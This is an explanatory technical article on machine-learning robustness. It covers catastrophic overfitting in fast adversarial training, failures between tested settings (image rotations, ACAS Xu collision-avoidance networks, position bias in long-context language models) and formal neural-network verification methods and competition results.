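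In experiments that mostly used an epsilon of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the part of the perturbation that images of the same class share. This raised the final accuracy of random-start training under 50-step PGD from 0 to 21 per cent. They also found that collapsed networks had some unusually extreme weights, and that penalising these weights kept all three of their training runs stable.

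These results fit the backdoor explanation but don't establish it, because a penalty can prevent a collapse for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in collapsed networks, which is surprising if each class has its own pattern. They answer that the pattern makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. Pan retrained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved it every 100 batches. The collapse happened between two consecutive saves:

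| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | 44 | 11 |
| Accuracy on original images (%) | 73 | 80 |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pan had also kept a running average of the weights, and a network using this average still had a PGD accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent. Moving in a straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training did almost nothing to bring them back.

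This explanation accounts for why networks rarely recover, but it accounts less well for why they collapse. Pan suggests that random noise in training can cause the drift, but says the drift has a consistent direction under plain FGSM training, the method used in this experiment. A nearly flat training loss is also hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network, unless most of that gain came after the period Pan measured.

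Several of these explanations could be true at once. A network that relied on clues in the perturbation would probably be very non-linear near each image, and it might become so with little change in its training loss. The order of events somewhat supports the linearity explanation. With more frequent measurements, Pan found that the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before PGD accuracy dropped.

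### Weak attacks can report rising robustness

After a collapse, the gradient near an image may no longer point towards the failures in its box. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. It makes a network look robust to attacks that use a few gradient steps, even though stronger attacks break it easily.

In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with an attack of three steps of 2/255 rose, eventually to 86 per cent, while robust accuracy measured with the ten-step attack collapsed. So a developer who distrusted the training attack and checked with a slightly stronger one could still have concluded that the network was improving.

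Even 50-step PGD can overestimate robustness. Another of Pan's collapsed networks scored 25.6 per cent under 50-step PGD but only 7.6 per cent under *AutoAttack*, a standard set of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Evaluators need a stronger and more varied search than the one used to train the network.

### Where the fixes stand

Kim and colleagues' fix is to test points inside the interval during training. Their method finds the FGSM direction, tests a few evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the misclassified point nearest to the original input. If the network gets them all right, the method trains on the full-size perturbation. On the creased function, tests at t = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would find the failure at 0.75.

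With three test points per image, the method took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for ordinary one-step training and 11.1 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 33.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for one-step training and 40.5 per cent for seven-step training. Using the same average perturbation size for every image did not prevent the collapse, so the benefit came from adjusting the size to each image. But on a shorter training schedule, where ordinary one-step training did not collapse, the method lowered accuracy from 45.5 to 37.8 per cent.

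Huang and colleagues also adjust the step for each image, but they make it smaller when the gradient is larger. This adds almost no training time, because one-step training already calculates the gradient.

Pan and Yao's benchmark compares 21 training methods, including multi-step ones, with the same networks and training settings. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
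|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 5,612 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1 | 1,902 |
| Kim and colleagues' fix | 38.3 | 2,121 |
| FGSM | 37.3 | 1,996 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training. Both perform nearly as well as multi-step training in less than half the time.

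Kim and colleagues' fix scores 51.5 per cent under 50-step PGD, 13 points more than under AutoAttack. For the top four methods in the table, the gap is 4 to 6 points. The gap may be larger for the fix because it removes failures along the line it checks but leaves others in directions that PGD tends to miss. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments the gap was less than 2 points, so the benchmark's training settings may also be responsible.

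The benchmark partly hides collapses because it evaluates each network at the point in training when its PGD accuracy on held-out images was highest. FGSM training scores 37.3 per cent, but it collapsed in all three of Pan's reruns with the same settings, between the 19th and 21st epochs. Another method, ELLE, which encourages local linearity, averaged 32.5 per cent over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.3. Two runs at about 47 per cent and one at about 3 would produce those figures.

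Pan's own fix resets the weights to their running average if PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Pan added this to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45 per cent, about the same as for the best multi-step method. Pan points out that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The resets also don't work for plain FGSM training, because its average weights eventually drift too.

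A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 10.2 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for LIET and 19.8 per cent for multi-step training with averaged weights.

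## Where else do AI systems fail between tested settings?

An attacker has to calculate the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce, but conditions such as the angle of a camera, the distance to another aircraft or the position of a fact in a long document vary in ordinary use. Researchers have also looked for failures between the tested values of these conditions.

### Turned and shifted pictures

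Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested whether classifiers still recognise a picture that has been rotated by up to 30° either way and shifted by up to about 10 per cent of its size. Because they varied only one angle and two shifts, they could search a grid of 775 versions of each picture, combining 31 angles, 2° apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts.

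The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks. In the last two columns, a picture counts as correct only if the network recognised every version of it.

| Dataset | Original pictures (%) | One random rotation and shift (%) | Every rotation (%) | Every rotation and shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3 | 94.2 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
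| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, about 22 per cent of the images passed at every angle but failed once shifts were allowed, so testing rotation alone would have missed them. Robustness to pixel perturbations didn't help much. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 6.0 per cent on the full CIFAR-10 grid. A similar network for MNIST scored 1.2 per cent, far below the ordinary MNIST network.

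A classifier's accuracy doesn't always fall as an image is rotated further. As the image turns, its bright strokes pass over different pixels. Suppose brightness at one pixel strongly lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. If a stroke reaches that pixel at 12° and leaves it at 18°, the classifier may fail only between those angles. This can happen even if the classifier is linear in the pixel values, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. Shifts can behave similarly, because moving an image by a whole pixel leaves it sharp, while moving it by half a pixel averages neighbouring pixels and blurs it.

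Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift and found many separate peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, so it can miss higher ones. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's accuracy was 62.7 per cent against a 200-step gradient search, but 20.1 per cent against ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each picture. For pixel perturbations, gradient search usually works better than random sampling.

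Engstrom and colleagues also marked the angles at which 50 ImageNet pictures fooled the network, and described the set of failing angles as "nonconvex and not contiguous". That description alone doesn't prove that any picture passed at both ends of the range and failed in between, because a picture that passes when upright and fails at both −30° and 30° also has a failing set in two pieces. The peaks in the loss are better evidence, because a loss with a peak between two angles isn't quasiconvex. In-between failures probably occurred, but we don't know how common they were, because Engstrom and colleagues don't count the pictures that passed at both extremes and failed at a smaller angle.

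Testing on a grid also leaves the settings between grid points untested. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used the same number of grid points, then rechecked some of its networks with 7,500 transformations per picture. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the coarser grid gave a good estimate for those networks. But only a proof that covers a whole range of angles could rule out failures between the grid points.

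Training on rotated and shifted pictures helped, especially when the developers searched for bad cases. Training on random rotations and shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the full grid from 2.8 to 58.9 per cent, and training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture raised it to 69.2 per cent. On ImageNet, training on random versions added less than 2 points, while training on the worst of ten added 21 points.

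### Aircraft guided by a compressed table

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best action in advance for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables with nearly 90 million grid points each. Each point is a combination of distance, direction, heading, the two aircraft's speeds and the time until they reach the same altitude. In flight, the system rounds the real encounter to the nearest grid point and looks up the advice, which is to do nothing ("clear of conflict") or make a weak or strong turn left or right.

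The tables take up several gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore trained neural networks to reproduce them and found in simulations that the networks performed as well as the original table. A version with 45 small networks became a standard test case for verification research. Unlike the table, these networks accept any distance or angle, including values between grid points.

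Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for collisions in *closed loop*, which means following the aircraft as each piece of advice changes its path and so the next input to the networks. They made the task easy for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

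1. Divide all the ways two aircraft can come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude into about 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, and keep the ones in which the networks would have ordered the turn that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the trail leads back to a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

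When a trail reached a starting point, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the direction to the intruder crossed from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision, and the advice jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Those two angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the networks' input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

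Random testing would rarely have found these cases. An average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Across 150 million of these different-altitude encounters, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

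These collisions show that the networks are unsafe, but they aren't clear examples of failure between passed tests, because that would require the networks to be right at the table's grid points. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table at those points, the networks matched it on 92 to 99 per cent of the points where the right advice was to do nothing, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the points that required a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from a change of version, since the networks use nine values for the time to reach the same altitude and Boniol and colleagues' table uses ten. Bak and Tran also didn't test whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

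Other researchers have checked continuous regions instead of grid points. One requirement for ACAS Xu is that doing nothing should never be rated the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this requirement somewhere, and proves that one of them does so in at least 2.35 per cent of the region. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found a similar fault in networks that order climbs and descents. After ordering a climb, one network switched to a descent when this was unsafe.

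A *Safety Net* combines a network with the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version divided a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes, with boundaries at the table's grid values, and checked the network over each whole box. The paper's own version, for simplified collision-avoidance systems, checks every grid point and stores a correction for each one the network gets wrong. This guarantees the right advice at the grid points but not between them.

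Engineers could close that gap by rounding each input to the grid before it reaches the network, as the original table does. However, the aircraft would still fly through positions between the grid points. Bak and Tran found collisions in the rounded system too, and could prove it safe only under tighter limits, such as an aircraft speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

### What lies between two prompts?

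We can average two pictures or two aircraft encounters because each is a list of numbers, but we can't average two prompts. For example, no text is halfway between "Translate this letter" and "Is this mushroom poisonous?"

Even similar prompts have no natural midpoint. "Give him the red pill" and "Give her the blue pill" differ by two words, while "Give her the red pill" and "Give him the blue pill" each differ from both by one. The four sentences are like the corners of a square that has no sentences on its edges or inside it. If a model handles the original pair but fails on one of the others, it has failed at an untested corner rather than between corners.

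Language models convert words into lists of numbers, which we can average. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a task that represents whole sentences this way and requires a proof that a network correctly classifies every point within a box-shaped range of these numbers. But many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a harmless rewording of a sentence may fall outside it.

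For text, "between" has meaning only on a scale that the tester chooses, such as the position of a fact, the length of the document or the share of misspelt letters. Many different texts share each value on the scale, so researchers usually report an average. Some scales have few enough values to test them all. If a prompt contains 20 passages, for example, a tester can try the important one in all 20 positions.

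### Facts in the middle of a long text

The best-known example of such a scale comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It tested language models on 2,655 questions, giving them 20 short Wikipedia passages with each question, only one of which contained the answer. It placed that passage in five different positions. Moving the passage doesn't change the right answer, so an ideal model would do equally well at every position.

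| Position of the useful passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | Claude-1.3 (%) | LongChat-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| No passages supplied | 56.1 | 48.3 | 35.0 |

Whether the models passed at the ends depends on the requirement. If a model only has to be more accurate with the passages than without them, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed at both ends and failed at the 10th and 15th positions, though by less than 3 percentage points. Claude-1.3 and LongChat-13B passed at every position, though their accuracy varied. If the requirement were 80 per cent accuracy, all three models would have failed at every position.

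These averages also don't show whether a model answered any particular question correctly at both ends but incorrectly in the middle. Kim and colleagues' distortion measure counts such failures for images. Based on its figures alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo could have correctly answered in the middle every question it answered correctly at both ends.

The pattern persists in newer models, but it has become small in tests like the original one. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same five positions among 20 passages, with 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models still did better at the ends. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, or about ten questions out of 500. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap had been 22 points. DeepSeek models that reasoned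 at length before answering performed even more evenly across positions.

Liu and colleagues filled the other 19 places with passages that a search system had ranked as relevant, while Li and colleagues used randomly chosen irrelevant passages, which make the useful passage easier to spot. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the easier test. But when Liu and colleagues tried random passages, their models still did worse when the useful passage was in the middle, so better models probably account for much of the improvement.

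Harder tasks still produce large drops. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long text made up of other maths problems, either with worked solutions or without answers. They measured length in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The table shows results for one older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, and four newer ones.

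| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end (%) | Middle (%) | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end (%) | Middle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but many of these drops are far larger. Three of the newer models coped well when the problems around the target were solved, but all four did much worse when those problems were unanswered. The models could evidently solve the target problems, because when the researchers added a second copy of the target at the end of the 8,000-token text, accuracy returned to within 4 points of its usual level there.

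The models may have been answering the wrong problems. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 per cent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the text matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 per cent for problems at the end. When a text is full of unanswered questions, a model may reasonably take the last one as the one to answer. The experiment also didn't test problems at the start of the text, so it shows that models passed at the end and failed in the middle, but not that they passed at both ends.

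A result from Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) comes closer to that. They hid ten invented facts in a long text based on Balzac's novels and asked about each one. At its maximum length of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini found all ten facts when most were near the beginning and end, but none when they were tightly clustered around the centre. Gemini 2.5 Flash found eight in both cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nine in the first case and ten in the second.

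Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate that chance would produce a contrast as large as GPT-5-mini's only about once in 100,000 trials. This calculation assumes the ten answers are independent, but the model gave them all in one response, so a single bad response could make all ten wrong. GPT-5-mini also found six of the ten facts when they followed a different pattern centred on the middle. GPT-5-mini certainly failed on facts in the middle in one trial, but this is weak evidence of how often it would fail in others.

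The weak point can also lie outside the middle of a text. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they often recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on long programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, fell to 40 per cent when the relevant code came first. *MGAL* (2026) found the usual drop in performance in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. Adding one test at the midpoint would therefore catch some of these failures and miss others.

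*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the dip is inevitable in deep *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Its mathematical analysis finds that even before training, the beginning and end of a text influence the output more than the middle does. The imbalance grew during the first 100 training steps, but full training takes far more steps. Li and colleagues' nearly flat results suggest that later training and longer reasoning can largely overcome the imbalance, at least when the text is only 20 passages long.

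## How can every point between the tests be covered by proof?

A finite number of tests can prove something about infinitely many conditions if we also know a limit on how much the requirement function can change between tests. Engineers can sometimes work out this limit from the physics. For a neural network, they have to calculate it from the weights, which can take a lot of computing. They can also restrict the network's design so that testing a few corners is enough, but this can make the network less accurate.

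### A grid with a limit on the slope

A function g has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving a distance d never changes g by more than Ld. Suppose a system passes at u with a margin of m, so that g(u) = −m. At a distance d from u, g is at most −m + Ld, which is at most zero when d ≤ m/L. The test at u therefore covers every condition within m/L of u.

If one parameter runs from 0 to 1, L is 10 and the system passes each test by at least 0.5, then each test covers 0.05 on either side. Ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover the whole range. With more parameters, we can measure distance by the largest change in any one of them, so that each test covers a small square or box. Ten tests per axis make 100 tests for two parameters and a million for six, and a colour picture with 3,072 values would need 10^3072.

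The result depends on having the right L. The vibrating machine passed four tests, at r = 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, with margins between 1.21 and 2.67. Its amplification curve is steepest near resonance, where it changes by about 80 per unit of r. With L = 80, the four tests together cover only about 7 per cent of the speed range, which is clearly too little for a proof.

A valid L has to come from a calculation that holds over the whole range, because a sample can miss the steepest part as easily as it misses the peak. An engineer who estimated L from the test results would get 1.4, since the largest change between neighbouring tests is 0.94 over a distance of 0.67. With that value, the same four tests would appear to cover every speed, including the resonance they missed.

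For a ReLU network, a valid L is easy to calculate but usually larger than necessary. Take the two-unit network from before, f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5). The first unit can contribute a slope of at most 1 and the second at most 2, so L = 3 is valid. The true slope is 1 before the crease and −1 after it, so L = 1 is enough. Using L = 3 instead of 1 triples the number of tests, and in a deep network the overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

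In high dimensions, this method is practical only if one test covers the whole perturbation box. If a classifier is right on the original image by a margin of more than L × epsilon, that test proves it is right throughout the box. If the margin is smaller, the box must be divided, and even halving each axis gives 2^3072 boxes to test.

### Sending a whole interval through the network

*Bound propagation* calculates what a network can output for a whole range of inputs at once. The simplest version tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

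In the two-unit network, suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and f has the same limit of 0.25 as before. Then relu(x) and 2 relu(x − 0.5) both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but very loose, since the true range is 0 to 0.5. The difference could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first unit while it was 0.5 or less in the second.

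Shorter intervals give tighter bounds. Here are the results for four equal parts, along with a test at the midpoint of each:

| x | relu(x) | 2 relu(x − 0.5) | Interval bounds on f | f at the midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | proved safe |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | real violation |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.375 | real violation |
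| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 | undecided |

The first part is safe at every point, including the untested ones. The last part is safe too, but interval bounds can't prove it. At x = 0.75, f is exactly 0.25, and on any short interval from 0.75 to 0.75 + w the upper bound is 0.25 + w, so more splitting shrinks the undecided region but never removes it.

### Bounds that remember the input

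Interval bounds are loose because they discard the fact that both units receive the same x. *Linear bounds* keep x in the formula. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is always on, so relu(x) is just x. The second unit may be on or off, which makes it *unstable*. Its graph has a crease at x = 0.5, but it lies between two straight lines:

α(x − 0.5) ≤ relu(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into f gives

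0 ≤ f(x) ≤ α + (1 − 2α)x

The upper bound is x when α = 0 and 1 − x when α = 1, and both reach 1. When α = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5 everywhere, so the linear bounds are 0 and 0.5, which match the true range exactly without any splitting.

Verification programs automatically adjust each slope to tighten the final bound. In a network with thousands of unstable units, the bounds are rarely exact because each layer adds some slack.

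### Splitting until every part is settled

When an upper bound exceeds the limit, either the network fails or the bound is too loose. Branch and bound, which Bertsimas and colleagues used for convex requirements, can determine which. A verifier can split the range of inputs, as in the table, or split an unstable unit into "on" and "off" cases, since the unit is linear in each. In the two-unit network, f is x when the second unit is off and 1 − x when it is on. Splitting on that unit also proves the part from 0.75 to 1 that intervals left undecided, because 1 − x is at most 0.25 there.

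*Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes the procedure for large networks. If the bound for a part proves the requirement, the verifier discards that part. Otherwise it picks another unstable unit and splits again. Once it has split on every unstable unit, the part that remains is linear and the answer is exact. The search therefore always ends, though N unstable units can produce up to 2^N parts. The method also builds each on-or-off condition into the bound calculation. A linear programming solver can handle these conditions too, but it is slower and can't use graphics processors.

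The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines adjustable slopes with this kind of splitting. Its developers keep looking for ways to examine fewer parts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition that discards regions within a part that cannot contain a violation, even when the rest of the part is unsettled. It more than halved the running time on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions.

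### Why an exact answer can take so long

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the requirement or finds a violation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem such a verifier must solve is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

The two-unit network helps to explain why. On the interval from 0 to 1, f is zero at both ends and positive in between. If a network adds up f over many inputs, the sum is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring the sum to be zero therefore makes the inputs behave like true-or-false variables, even though they can take any value from 0 to 1.

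The network also has one unit for each condition of a 3-SAT problem. For "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", the unit relu(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of all the units can reach zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. A fast way to decide whether a network's output can reach zero somewhere in a box would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

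This construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks this simple, even when the weights and constants take only three values.

Another exact approach is *mixed-integer programming*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit has input z between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let y be its output. Add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and require

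y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 1, these conditions force y = z with z at least zero, so the unit is on. If d = 0, they force y = 0 with z at most zero, so it is off. A standard solver can search all the combinations of d for the worst output. Bound propagation can supply tight values of l and u, which speed up the search. It also shows which units never change state and so need no d.

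Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, first ignores the creases and solves only the linear part of the problem. It splits on a unit when it can't make progress otherwise. They used it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 units each. Some of those early cases took days, and others never finished.

### What verifiers can now prove

The developers of these programs compare them in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs on 3,373 cases in the main track. Each case consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94 per cent, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. An intentionally simple program that ran a PGD attack and then calculated linear bounds,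 without splitting, solved 46 per cent.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Cases solved by the winner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5 |
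| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100 |

Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, which shows how far the field has come since 2017, although faster hardware also helped.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs. There were only 18 VGG-16 cases, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The proposers chose many of the cases for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic linear bound could settle, so the verifier would probably solve more than 80 per cent of ordinary images. Even so, the language models in everyday use are thousands of times larger than anything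 in the table.

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer the organisers marked wrong. One program made 955 errors, most of them because of a fault in how it reported violations. Two others made 94 and 58 errors, and alpha-beta-CROWN made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none and solved 3,108 cases. Its developers used an AI coding assistant to write it over two months.

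These counts can include false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another program finds a violation. On the transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the winner. Nobody produced a violation, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

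Two of the other benchmarks address this problem. One translates 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, and the other contains deliberately hidden violations that attacks such as PGD have trouble finding. The organisers hope eventually to require every claim of safety to come with a written proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

### Proving a classifier right at every angle

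Engstrom and colleagues could test a picture at 31 angles, but not at every angle in between. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues cover the whole range by combining a limit on the slope with linear bounds.

Their method, DeepG, first works out what each pixel can do as the picture turns. In one example, a pixel has these brightness values at five angles between 0 and 45°:

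| Angle (radians) | Brightness |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |

The line 1.07 − 0.9 × angle lies on or below all five points, but it may be above the true curve at other angles. DeepG therefore uses limits on the slope to bound how far the line could exceed the curve anywhere in the range. Here the excess is at most 0.1, including a tolerance, so lowering the line to 0.97 − 0.9 × angle makes it a valid lower bound at every angle. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way, then passes the lines for all the pixels to a network verifier.

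The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures for which Balunović and colleagues could prove that the network's answer stays correct over the whole range. They compare DeepG with interval bounds on each pixel, which do not capture how pixels change together.

| Pictures | Range | Proved with intervals (%) | Proved with DeepG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° either way | 7.1 | 87.8 |
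| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 28.4 | 87.8 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, random rotations caused mistakes on another 10.8 per cent of the pictures, so only 1.4 per cent remained undecided.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's step-by-step search with a fixed grid that a graphics processor can handle all at once. To limit the error to ε, the grid needs at least L × (width of the range) / (2ε) cells, by the same reasoning as the m/L rule. For the CIFAR-10 rotations, the time per picture fell from about 40 minutes to under 8 seconds, with the same number of proofs.

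Faster calculations allow finer splitting, which can prove cases that were undecided. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues divided the rotations into 6° intervals and proved that the network was right at every angle for 86 of the 98 pictures it had classified correctly. With 1° intervals, they proved this for all 98. The bounds from the 6° intervals had been too loose to prove it for the other 12.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On Tiny ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could prove robustness to rotations of up to 5° for only 18 of 100 pictures, using a network without special training for rotations. Each further kind of movement adds a dimension to the range that the proof must cover. For shifts of up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, they divided the range into 100 squares.

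In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues built a verifier fast enough to use during training, so that the network learns to be easy to verify. They also verified a network for autonomous driving.

### Building the condition into the network

Designers can choose a network for which a theorem already covers the in-between points, instead of searching an arbitrary network. One example is an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input.

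If the output is a convex function of the inputs and must stay below a limit across a box, checking the corners is enough. With six inputs, that takes 64 tests instead of the million in the grid example, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. With 3,072 inputs, there are far too many corners to test. If the output must stay above a limit, a downhill search can find the minimum.

A monotone network needs even fewer tests. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input never lowers the output. Testing it with every input at its highest value therefore gives the upper limit, and testing it with every input at its lowest value gives the lower limit. These two tests are enough even with 3,072 inputs. If raising an input should lower the output, as with the thickness of a beam, the designer reverses that input's sign first.

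A ReLU network with no negative weights is convex as well as monotone, so it can't represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. Designers who need such a curve have to use other kinds of units alongside ReLUs.

How much this restriction reduces accuracy depends on whether the true relationship has the required shape. Suppose the true relationship is the function f from the two-unit network, which rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0. Let h be a convex function that is never more than e away from f. Then h is at most e at both ends, so by convexity it is at most e in the middle. But h must also be at least 0.5 − e in the middle, so e is at least 0.25. A network that always outputs 0.25 has a maximum error of exactly 0.25, so no convex network can do better than this constant. For a similar reason, no monotone network can either. Under either restriction, the network can't use x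 to reduce its maximum error.

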